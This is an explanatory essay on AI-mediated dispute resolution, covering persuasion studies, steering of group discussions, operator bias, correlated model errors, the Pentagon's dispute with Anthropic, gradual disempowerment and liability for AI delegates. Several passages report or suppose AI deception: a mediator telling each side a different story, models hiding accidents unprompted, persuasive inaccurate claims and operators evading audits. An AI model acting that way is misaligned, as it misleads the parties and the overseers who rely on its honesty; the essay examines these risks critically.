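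Participants rank only four of the Habermas Machine's 64 draft statements and never see the other 60, according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026). Each of the four has already beaten 15 others in a simulated election. This filter is meant to remove unpopular drafts, but the participants' vote could not reveal a bias in it. Tessler and colleagues did nothing special to make the drafts diverse, except to stop the model from suggesting exactly the same one twice.

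A human mediator who writes a single compromise also rejects every alternative, usually without recording them. An AI mediator has an advantage if its operator saves the discarded drafts, because a reviewer could then show them to the participants or a new panel and check whether the filter had removed one that people would have preferred.

Summaries create a similar risk when they leave views out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 language models summarised 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten public questions. The models tended to under-represent minority views without being told to. The Habermas Machine's revised statements slightly over-represented minority views, perhaps because participants could criticise the first version.

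Weinberg's proposal to let participants check how the system categorised their contributions would help here, since the people who hold a missing view are best placed to notice its absence. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds a similar demand in criticism of AI mediation. Asking a second AI to check may not work well. In the 2025 tests, general-purpose models' ratings of the summaries never correlated above 0.4 with human ratings. A small model trained for the job reached about 0.48, still too low to rely on. Newer models may have improved.

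### Steering a live discussion

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of steering in actual group decisions. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities from a list of nine, and their answers helped determine how the researchers gave away $7,200. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups each held one discussion without AI, one with an AI that summarised, and one with an AI that asked questions when it detected a problem such as premature agreement.

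The average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning AI than without AI, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising AI. Nobody had instructed either system to disfavour it. The transcripts suggest that the AI repeated unusual proposals from individual members, which made those figures seem more legitimate and turned them into reference points. Groups did not reach agreement significantly more often with AI than without it, but they already agreed so often without it that there was little room for improvement.

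Parisi and colleagues had not planned to look for steering, and with nine charities and two kinds of AI, they had 18 chances to find an effect by luck. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for a result this strong (p < .001). A bigger limitation is that the study included no human facilitators, and a person who kept repeating unusual proposals might have had the same effect.

The participants would have been poor at detecting the shift. They preferred the discussions with AI, and many said it made the conversation more inclusive, but members did not share the talking any more equally. An outsider reading a single transcript would probably have seen nothing wrong either. The researchers could see the shift only by comparing hundreds of discussions with and without AI.

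Bias in a human mediator can be easier to see. Garcia Ayala and colleagues describe a school dispute between Central American and Armenian students in which a junior mediator got drawn into side conversations in Spanish slang with the Central American students. The Armenian students, who had reason to object, could see what was happening. They withdrew, and the mediation stalled.

An AI system can influence a group without having an official role. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that agents not acting as mediators could still change the conventions people settled on, through many small adaptations. To an outsider, the resulting consensus may look like one people reached on their own.

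But AI does not always have this much influence. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 96 people in South Korea worked in groups of three seniors and one junior. In some groups, an AI argued against the emerging majority or passed on the junior's views. Across all conditions, 80% of final decisions matched the seniors' preferences, and majority members discounted messages they thought an AI had written. With only 24 groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, an AI probably has more trouble influencing people who hold power and have already made up their minds than influencing strangers who are dividing someone else's money.

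### How persuasive AI can be

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics, not mediation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 UK adults. Those in the main treatment group talked to a language model instructed to persuade them of a political position. Their agreement rose by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points. With that combination, 29.7% of the AI's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. Giving the model information about the person increased agreement by less than one additional point.

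One of their methods closely resembles the Habermas Machine. A language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a reward model chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This made a small, freely downloadable model at least as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A mediator's developer could use the same method to look for wording that people already agree with or that moves them towards a chosen result, and the parties could not easily tell from the finished text which the developer had done.

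Many of the same researchers later compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They offered the best human performers cash prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| AI | 13.9 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
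| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Listeners could hardly tell when it was wrong, because the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up.

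Shorter texts can shift views too. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed mock search results about disputed health topics to 2,004 people. AI summaries stressing benefits or harms moved attitudes in the corresponding direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries stressing harms clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

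A mediator aims more to get a signature than to change attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI mediator might similarly get someone who was leaning towards a deal to sign it without improving their opinion of its terms.

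It is unclear how much of this applies to mediation. Signing a petition costs nothing, whereas a homeowner about to pay $13,000 has a reason to be careful and may have a lawyer. The other party can also object to a misleading claim if it hears one. But people may be less guarded with a mediator they believe is neutral. The amount an AI writes may also matter less, since the questioning AI in the charity experiment wrote only about 120 words per discussion, fewer than the three participants together.

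When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring in politics but much less so in mediation, because the homeowner's signature will still be binding after the persuasion has worn off.

### Different messages to each side

Private sessions give a mediator the most room to manipulate. They let a party speak without losing face, but they also let the mediator tell each side a different story. An AI mediator could warn the homeowner that a court would probably favour the builder, then warn the builder that it would probably favour the homeowner. Both would become more willing to settle, and neither could see the contradiction. The system might do this even if nobody told it to lie, since the models in Payne's crisis game also hid their accidents without being told to.

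Tessler and colleagues warn that one-to-one coaching carries extra risks of manipulation because it builds rapport. Their own system limits this danger by showing everyone the same statements. If an AI mediator holds private sessions, someone with both transcripts could find contradictory messages in minutes, but the parties would have to let that person read what they had said in confidence. Private sessions with a human mediator often leave no transcript to check.

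Steering the parties is sometimes acceptable. One divorce mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues about a husband who wanted his wife "on the street". The mediator persuaded him to accept a fairer agreement. Many people would approve of an AI that did the same openly, but they would have more reason to worry if it pushed just as hard for whichever terms would close the case soonest.

### Hidden aims set by the operator

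An operator can influence every case at once through the system's instructions, which the parties normally never see. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports a similar experiment, in which Democrats and Republicans in the United States discussed political topics with a language model that, without their knowledge, had a liberal bias, a conservative bias or none. Their opinions and budget decisions moved towards the model's bias, even when it conflicted with their own party's views. The models used are now obsolete, and the conversations had no opposing party who might have objected. Researchers do not yet seem to have tested an AI mediator with secret instructions to favour one side of a dispute.

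Bias can also come from how the operator makes money. Garcia Ayala and colleagues argue that an AI system priced per agreement may push for quick settlements, which favour whoever can decide fastest, and that its later training may over-represent the preferences of its highest-paying users. They have not tested either claim, but both are plausible. Human mediators who depend on repeat business from one company also have an incentive to favour it.

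A small bias is almost invisible in a single dispute. If the builder would accept $10,000 and the homeowner would pay $14,000, a proposal of $12,200 looks perfectly reasonable, even if the system adds $200 whenever the builder is the paying client. That is 5% of the $4,000 range. Suppose that fair proposals average the midpoint of the range but vary from case to case, with a standard deviation of 20% of the range. The number of disputes needed for an 80% chance of detecting the bias, at the usual 5% significance level, is

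n ≈ (2.8 × 20 / 5)² ≈ 125

The homeowner sees only one of what may be thousands of disputes the operator handles. Even with the operator's records, an outsider would need to know each side's real limits, which parties try to hide.

Investigators can test an AI mediator for bias towards paying clients more easily than they can test a human. They can submit the same invented dispute hundreds of times, changing only which side is the paying client, and check whether the proposals change. A human mediator would remember the case. An operator that recognised the test could defeat it by giving the investigators an unbiased version of the system. The operator also controls the stored instructions and training records, which would be better evidence.

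Warning people that a language model is biased only partly reduces its influence on them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a language model tried to talk people out of misconceptions, and its effect fell by 23% to 28% when they were warned that it was biased against their political party. The warning also made people less receptive to corrections of false beliefs. A party that disliked an honest mediator's proposals could therefore weaken the mediator's influence by accusing it of bias.

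## How influence could concentrate in a few systems and their owners

An AI mediator can gain a lot of influence without anyone manipulating it. If a few companies' models handle most of a country's disputes, the models' ordinary mistakes and the companies' business decisions affect everyone who uses those models.

### When errors stop cancelling

Suppose a thousand homeowners dispute their builders' bills, and 100 human mediators take ten cases each. Some mediators always propose too much and others always propose too little. Their biases favour neither side on average and have a standard deviation of $600. Then suppose one AI mediator handles all thousand cases instead, and always proposes $200 too much.

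The typical size of the average error across all the cases is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Here σ is the typical error of one mediator, n is the number of mediators, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they all err identically).

| | Typical error in one case | Typical average error over 1,000 cases | Money moved to one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent mediators | $600 | $60 | $60,000 |
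| 100 mediators, correlation 0.1 | $600 | $198 | $198,000 |
| One AI mediator | $200 | $200 | $200,000 |

The AI is three times as accurate in a single case, so a homeowner has a good reason to choose it. But it moves $200,000 from homeowners to builders, more than three times what the independent mediators would typically move in either direction. Real mediators are not fully independent, since many take the same courses and want repeat business from the same companies. The middle row of the table shows that even a small shared tendency would make mediators almost as one-sided as the AI.

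A constant bias can also affect people who never use the AI. Once builders' lawyers know it adds $200, they have no reason to settle privately for less. The $200 then works like a rule about building disputes, although no legislature voted for it. But the company can correct a shared error everywhere with one update, while retraining 100 mediators takes years. This helps only if somebody measures the error and the company wants to fix it.

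### Whether a second model makes different mistakes

Using several suppliers would solve much of this problem if their models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models, which are the ones an arbitration body would want to buy, had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

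Some of this overlap is harmless, since people also fall for tempting wrong answers. Settlements also differ from test questions in that they often have a range of reasonable answers. Newer evidence on advice comes from the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, who compared every pair of their eight models. In the escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs gave significantly different patterns of answers, compared with 10 on arms control, 5 on stopping other states' nuclear programmes, and 0 on whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons itself. Part of the decline may come from the smaller number of scenarios in the last three areas (25 each, compared with 76 for escalation), which makes differences harder to detect. Still, a government that consulted a second model might get different advice on one question and much the same advice on another.

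Averaging the answers of several AI models helps less when the models tend to make the same errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, an invented figure, averaging any number of models would still leave at least about 71% of one model's typical error. It would be useful to give the same disputes to several AI mediators and see whether they lean towards the same side.

### One supplier behind both parties and the mediator

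The homeowner's agent, the builder's agent and the AI mediator could have different brand names but all run on one company's model. That company might then hold both sides' secret limits, $14,000 and $10,000. A law firm could not normally represent both sides and also employ the mediator, but people using three different apps may not realise that the apps share a supplier.

Whether the supplier can read the limits depends on where the model runs. An ordinary app usually sends each message to computers that the supplier or its cloud partner controls, so the parties have to trust a promise about who looks at it. A party that runs a downloaded model on its own machines does not need that promise.

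The supplier can also change the model, so two homeowners with identical disputes a month apart might receive different proposals. It can withdraw the model too, perhaps halfway through a mediation, by closing the product, raising the price or banning a user. Downloading the model protects against both, though any bias from training would remain.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026, two American courts considered how much power a supplier keeps over a model after handing it over. The supplier was Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred two military uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused.

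On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He relied on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that the company could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Michael also said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the company's limits.

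Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists facts the government no longer disputed. After delivering a model to the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and cannot see what users type. The model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, since Hegseth had also threatened to force the company to supply Claude as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael was still negotiating and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

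The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September, voting two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, passed in 2018. On the point about access, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

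The two rulings are compatible because the California case concerned a narrower legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Their facts are also compatible, since a supplier may have no control over the model a customer runs today but a lot of control over the one it will run next year. Parties to a single mediation could protect themselves by keeping one version until they finish, but a court or ministry that plans to use AI mediators for a decade could not protect itself this way.

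The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law was meant for deliberate, deceptive subversion, not for a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) sides with the government, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

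On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The appeals court decided that the Pentagon could treat Anthropic's influence over future versions of Claude as a risk without waiting for evidence of bad intent. Neither court found that Anthropic had tampered with Claude. A homeowner using an AI mediator has at least as much reason to worry about its supplier, because the homeowner cannot test the model first.

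The case also shows that a government can have power over a supplier. After President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, some blocked Claude almost immediately. A mediation at one of those agencies that depended on Claude would have lost its mediator, and Anthropic could not have prevented it. A foreign government negotiating with the United States through an American company's model might also consider that the U.S. government had threatened to force one such company to drop its restrictions.

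### Models that favour some states

A mediator between states needs to treat them alike. Jensen and colleagues cite an evaluation built on United Nations Security Council records, in which language models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. This alone does not prove that the models are unfair, because the Council often discusses wars that one side started, and a model that sides against an invader may be applying the UN Charter. The UN's guidance also allows mediators to uphold universal principles.

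The nuclear benchmark allows a cleaner comparison because it varied only the country. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. That pattern might be defensible in an adviser but would be a problem in a mediator. A system that tends to predict threats from one country might draft stricter inspections for it before its delegation has said anything.

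Choosing models from rival countries may not fix this. Four of the eight came from Chinese companies, so at least three Chinese models showed the North Korea pattern. Pairing an American model with a Chinese one would probably have reproduced the pattern, and agreement between models from rival powers could look like proof of neutrality.

A mediation team could test for this kind of bias by swapping the two countries' names in a draft problem and checking whether the model proposes different terms. The test works for an invented border dispute but less well for a real one, because a model can recognise the countries from the map and the history. The delegations would also have to believe the result. Mathen and Sharma report that AI in peace processes raises concerns about sovereignty. States already object to human envoys whose nationality they distrust, and they could reasonably object to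 a model from a country they distrust.

### Loss of negotiating skill

A person who can reject an AI's proposal needs to know enough about negotiation to spot its flaws, and that skill could fade with disuse. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed doctors in Poland whose clinics had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

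AI will probably take over small, simple disputes first, and beginner negotiators learn on those. If beginners can no longer get this work, the profession will eventually run out of experienced negotiators.

But AI could also make people better negotiators. Language models play angry buyers in experiments, and a trainee could practise a hundred difficult conversations with them before having a real one. Whether skill rises or falls probably depends on whether institutions pay for this practice once they no longer need the trainees' labour.

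### How societies could lose control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people to run them. Officials can refuse an order, workers can strike and soldiers can desert. If AI systems replace these people one task at a time, institutions have less reason to respond to human interests, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

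Applied to conflicts, the argument is that a ministry could gradually lose the ability to negotiate without AI. It first lets AI draft its negotiating positions to save time. Rival ministries do the same to keep up, and soon the drafts arrive too fast for anyone to read properly. The ministry stops hiring junior negotiators. Ten years later, the minister can still legally switch the system off, but no one on staff can do its job. Each decision is sensible on its own, but together they hand foreign policy over to AI without anyone having voted for that.

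Replacing one AI model with another shows that a customer can keep control over its supplier, but it is little evidence that an institution unhappy with the results could return the work to people who had stopped doing it. The Pentagon ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, but it was moving to other AI suppliers, not back to people. Even this change was difficult. Until recently, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and staff had to remove it piece by piece.

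The argument is plausible as a warning about where things could head, but weaker as a forecast. It depends critically on governments losing the human alternative, which they can prevent fairly cheaply by keeping a trained team and using it regularly. It is unclear, though, whether they will keep paying for a team that usually does worse than the software.

### How AI could spread bargaining power

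Power over disputes is already concentrated. A large company can afford better lawyers than its customers, and platforms often write the rules for complaints against themselves. Pattison and colleagues, one of whom works at the AI company Imbue, argue that AI agents could shift some power to customers. An agent could challenge an unfair charge, compare the small print of ten contracts, or help a customer move to a rival service. Agents could also find other customers with the same grievance and coordinate a complaint or a mass departure, which few people have time to organise over a $40 fee.

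This argument is serious, and for small claims it seems stronger than the worry about concentration. In the invented example above, a homeowner who receives a proposal $200 too high might still save much more than that in legal fees.

Platforms can resist, however, by restricting automated access in their terms of service, as Pattison and colleagues report that Amazon, WhatsApp and others do. They think Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, points to an emerging standard that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. A platform with that veto could admit its own agent and block the one that bargains hardest. The researchers propose a strong presumption that people may send an agent wherever they are entitled to go themselves, but acknowledge that agents might collude or that one failure might spread through many of them.

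Even if agents succeeded completely, users would still depend on whoever supplies them. Power could move from platforms to both customers and model companies. Stronger agents also tend to get better prices, so customers who can pay for the best model may gain the most.

Researchers could find out which effect is larger by following disputes in places that adopt AI at different times. If AI spreads bargaining power, more people with small claims should pursue them, and the gap between what individuals and large companies recover from similar disputes should narrow. Researchers would also need to count people who gave up their claims, because an average over completed cases would miss them.

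To detect concentration, investigators would need to know which underlying model each mediator and delegate uses, since twenty brands might run on two models. They could also measure how closely those models' errors match. A court or company could switch off its main supplier for a week and record how many cases its staff or a second supplier finish. If ordinary claimants recover more money but cases stop when one company's model does, both sides of the argument are right, and the gains last only while the supplier's terms stay favourable.

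## Who answers when a delegated decision goes wrong

Suppose a private school is withholding the last $20,000 of a builder's bill because a gutter leaks. Its business manager sets up an AI delegate and lets it pay up to $15,000, in case the damage proves minor. An engineer then reports that the repair will cost $9,000, so the school thinks it owes $11,000.

An online mediation service feeds the engineer's report to its AI mediator, which misreads the repair cost as $900 and proposes that the school pay $14,500 and give up any further claim about the gutter. A human mediator employed by the service approves the proposal after looking at it for two minutes. The school's delegate also has the report, but relies on the mediator's summary and accepts within seconds. The school must now pay the $14,500 and repair the gutter itself, which leaves it $3,500 worse off than if the builder had deducted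 the repair cost from the bill.

### Whether the deal binds the school

An AI system cannot answer for the loss, because it owns nothing and is not a legal person. Its lack of legal personhood also means that it is not an agent in the legal sense, in the way a lawyer or an estate agent is. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

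UNCITRAL (2025) takes the same view in its model law on automated contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the result is surprising. Identifying that person may depend on who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. On any of these tests, the school accepted the $14,500. Some of this is already law in the United States, where an Ohio statute reproduced by the legal database Trellis lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing.

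These rules establish only who made the deal. Whether the school can get out of it or make someone else pay for it depends on other law.

A human agent who ignores instructions does not always bind the principal, because the other side may have had no good reason to think the agent had authority. This defence works poorly for software. If the delegate had accepted $16,000, the school would probably have to argue that its own tool had made a mistake. But UNCITRAL leaves the ordinary law of agency in place for people, including the business manager. If the manager had no authority to settle building disputes, and the builder should have known this, the school might not be bound by the deal.

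The school could have agreed with the builder beforehand that a person had to confirm any acceptance above a certain sum. Naming the sum would have weakened the school's bargaining position, but a platform could keep each side's limit secret and block any acceptance beyond it. Even that would not have helped here, because $14,500 was within the limit. Patel points out in *Contracting by agent* that assent becomes hard to locate when it is spread across settings, permissions and the moment of execution. The school had assented to a maximum price but had never considered giving up its claim about the gutter.

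### Companies held to what their chatbots said

The best-known case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

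Moffatt won because Air Canada had carelessly made a false statement, not because the chatbot had made a contract. The case therefore supports suing the mediation service over the $900 more strongly than it supports holding the school to the deal its delegate made.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result in May 2026. According to CMS's summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a medical practice's chatbot had falsely described two doctors as specialists. The court held the company responsible and said the company would be responsible even if it had programmed the chatbot only with correct data. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling was not final as of June.

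A Chinese court reached the opposite result. A user had asked a general-purpose AI app about a university, and the app invented a campus. Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* reports that the app promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued and lost. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding statement of its own, and that the developer had not authorised it to speak for the company.

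The results can be reconciled by looking at what each system was put online to do. Air Canada and the German practice deployed their chatbots to answer questions about their own services, whereas the Chinese developer did not deploy its app to offer strangers compensation. UNCITRAL's phrase "for that purpose" describes this difference, and it counts against the school, which had set up its delegate to make a deal.

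American courts have also considered who acts when an AI agent shops online. In March 2026, Amazon obtained an injunction barring Perplexity's shopping assistant from customers' accounts. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (Cooley, 2026) explains that an appeals court vacated it on 4 August because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The assistant worked from screenshots of the user's own browser, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges treated the assistant as a tool because the anti-hacking law punishes access by a person (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

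The ruling undercuts the standard that Pattison and colleagues saw emerging from the case, under which an agent would need permission from both the user and the platform. But it applies only to anti-hacking law, so claims in contract and tort remain open. The judges also accepted that the outcome might differ for an agent that is more autonomous or contacts a website directly. None of these cases concerned a settlement negotiated by an AI delegate, so the school's lawyer would have to argue by analogy.

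### When a mistake undoes the deal

*AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, June 2026) reports that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer because the offer was too generous. Most legal systems let a business withdraw an ordinary offer before the customer accepts. After acceptance, the business needs a better reason, such as a mistake the customer knew about.

Under an optional article of the model law, the builder could not rely on the delegate's acceptance if the school could not reasonably have expected it and the builder knew or should have known that the school did not expect it. The school might well satisfy the first condition by pointing to the tenfold misreading, though that argument will get weaker as people learn to expect such errors from AI systems. The second condition is harder to meet because paying $14,500 on a $20,000 bill looks like an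 ordinary compromise. The builder had reason for suspicion only if the proposal mentioned the $900 and the builder had read the engineer's report.

The leading case on mistakes in contracts made between machines is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine, which ran the exchange, reversed the trades. The court refused to treat the trades as void for mistake. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test is whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and acted to take advantage of that. Anything the programmer learned up to the time of the contract counts. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have set a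 contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong, according to Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic contracts*.

The disagreement matters more with language models. Suppose the builder also uses an AI delegate and never opens its log, which contains the sentence "the mediator has misread the repair cost, so accept quickly". If only a human's knowledge counts, the builder keeps the $14,500 and has a good reason never to read logs. Counting the log as the builder's knowledge would treat a tool as if it had a mind. UNCITRAL considered a rule on states of mind but left the question to judges. Mance's test works better here because it depends on what a reasonable person would have realized from the circumstances, so no one has to decide what a program knew.

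Both tests work best for very large errors. A price 250 times too high is obviously a mistake, but the school would probably have to bear its $3,500 loss unless someone could prove that the builder had noticed the misreading.

### Who might repay the $3,500

The school would do better to pursue the companies than to discipline the business manager. Disciplining the manager would not recover the school's money, and the manager might fairly reply that the limit was reasonable when it was set.

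The school would rely on its service contract in a claim against the delegate's provider, and the model law does not affect such claims. A human lawyer who accepted a settlement without opening the engineer's report would probably be negligent. But a software company usually owes only what its terms promise, and those terms often limit compensation to the fees the customer has paid.

The mediation service made the original error, but to win against it on the same basis as Moffatt, the school would have to show that the service owed it a duty of care and carelessly made a false statement, and that the school suffered a loss by reasonably relying on that statement. Reasonable reliance would be the hardest to show because the school's own delegate already had the correct figure, whereas the tribunal in Moffatt saw no reason why Air Canada's customers should check one part of its website against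 another.

The developer of the underlying model is furthest from the school and may have no contract with it. The developer can also argue that the service chose how to use the model and should have checked important numbers. In the Hangzhou case, the court treated generative AI as a service, so the user could not rely on strict product liability and had to prove fault. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) dates that ruling to 29 December 2025. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for losses from a bad bargain.

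The service might have scanned the page badly, or the model might have misread a perfect scan, so each company can blame another. An expert who could trace the error might cost more than $3,500. If the same fault affected a thousand settlements, the customers could split the expert's fee, provided they found out about each other.

Businesses can agree in advance on who bears this risk. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out draft standard terms for automated deals, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May draft. Such terms are most useful when the parties have similar bargaining power, because a large platform could otherwise use them to make its customers bear the loss from every error.

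### Immunity for arbitrators, mediators and their software

A human who decides a dispute often cannot be sued for deciding it badly. Under England's Arbitration Act 1996, arbitrators are not liable for what they do in that role unless they act in bad faith, and the same protection covers their employees and agents. The Act also protects institutions when they appoint arbitrators, and an institution is not liable for an arbitrator's acts merely because it appointed them. The American Arbitration Association's commercial rules go further. Under them, the parties agree that neither the association nor the arbitrator is liable for damages.

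Arbitrators have immunity mainly so that they can decide without fear of the loser. It also stops the loser from reopening the case by suing them. If AI drafts the award, both reasons give its provider some claim to protection, since a lawsuit over the draft could become a second trial of the dispute. But it is unclear whether the English wording covers a software supplier, which is usually an independent business rather than the arbitrator's employee or agent. An institution that supplies the draft also does more than appoint an arbitrator.

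Full immunity would be a mistake. A company whose system drafts thousands of awards can test it before use and correct a fault everywhere, and the threat of paying damages gives it a good reason to do both. A court could protect judgments about how much weight the evidence deserves while allowing claims over mechanical errors, such as reading $9,000 as $900. The two would sometimes be hard to tell apart, because a system might ignore a paragraph of evidence through a fault or because it gave the paragraph little weight.

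Mediators have a weaker case for immunity because the parties can refuse their proposals. American courts have still granted it to some court-appointed mediators, as a federal appeals court did in Wagshal v. Foster (1994). Private mediators rely more on contract clauses for protection. The school's mediation service could do the same, so its terms of use may matter more than legal immunity.

### Whether a human reviewer catches the error

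The service's human mediator was supposed to prevent this. Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that arbitrators who receive AI drafts may slide from original reasoning into "post-hoc validation". One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion despite evidence against it.

Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast scans with suggestions from a supposed AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023).

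| Radiologist's experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These rates would not carry over directly to mediation, because grading a scan takes fine judgment, whereas anyone who opened the engineer's report could see that the repair cost $9,000. But a reviewer who has read a fluent summary has little reason to open the report.

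It also matters when people see the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues, in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), asked people to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy most when they saw it before making their own judgment. This supports having people write down a provisional view before they see the advice.

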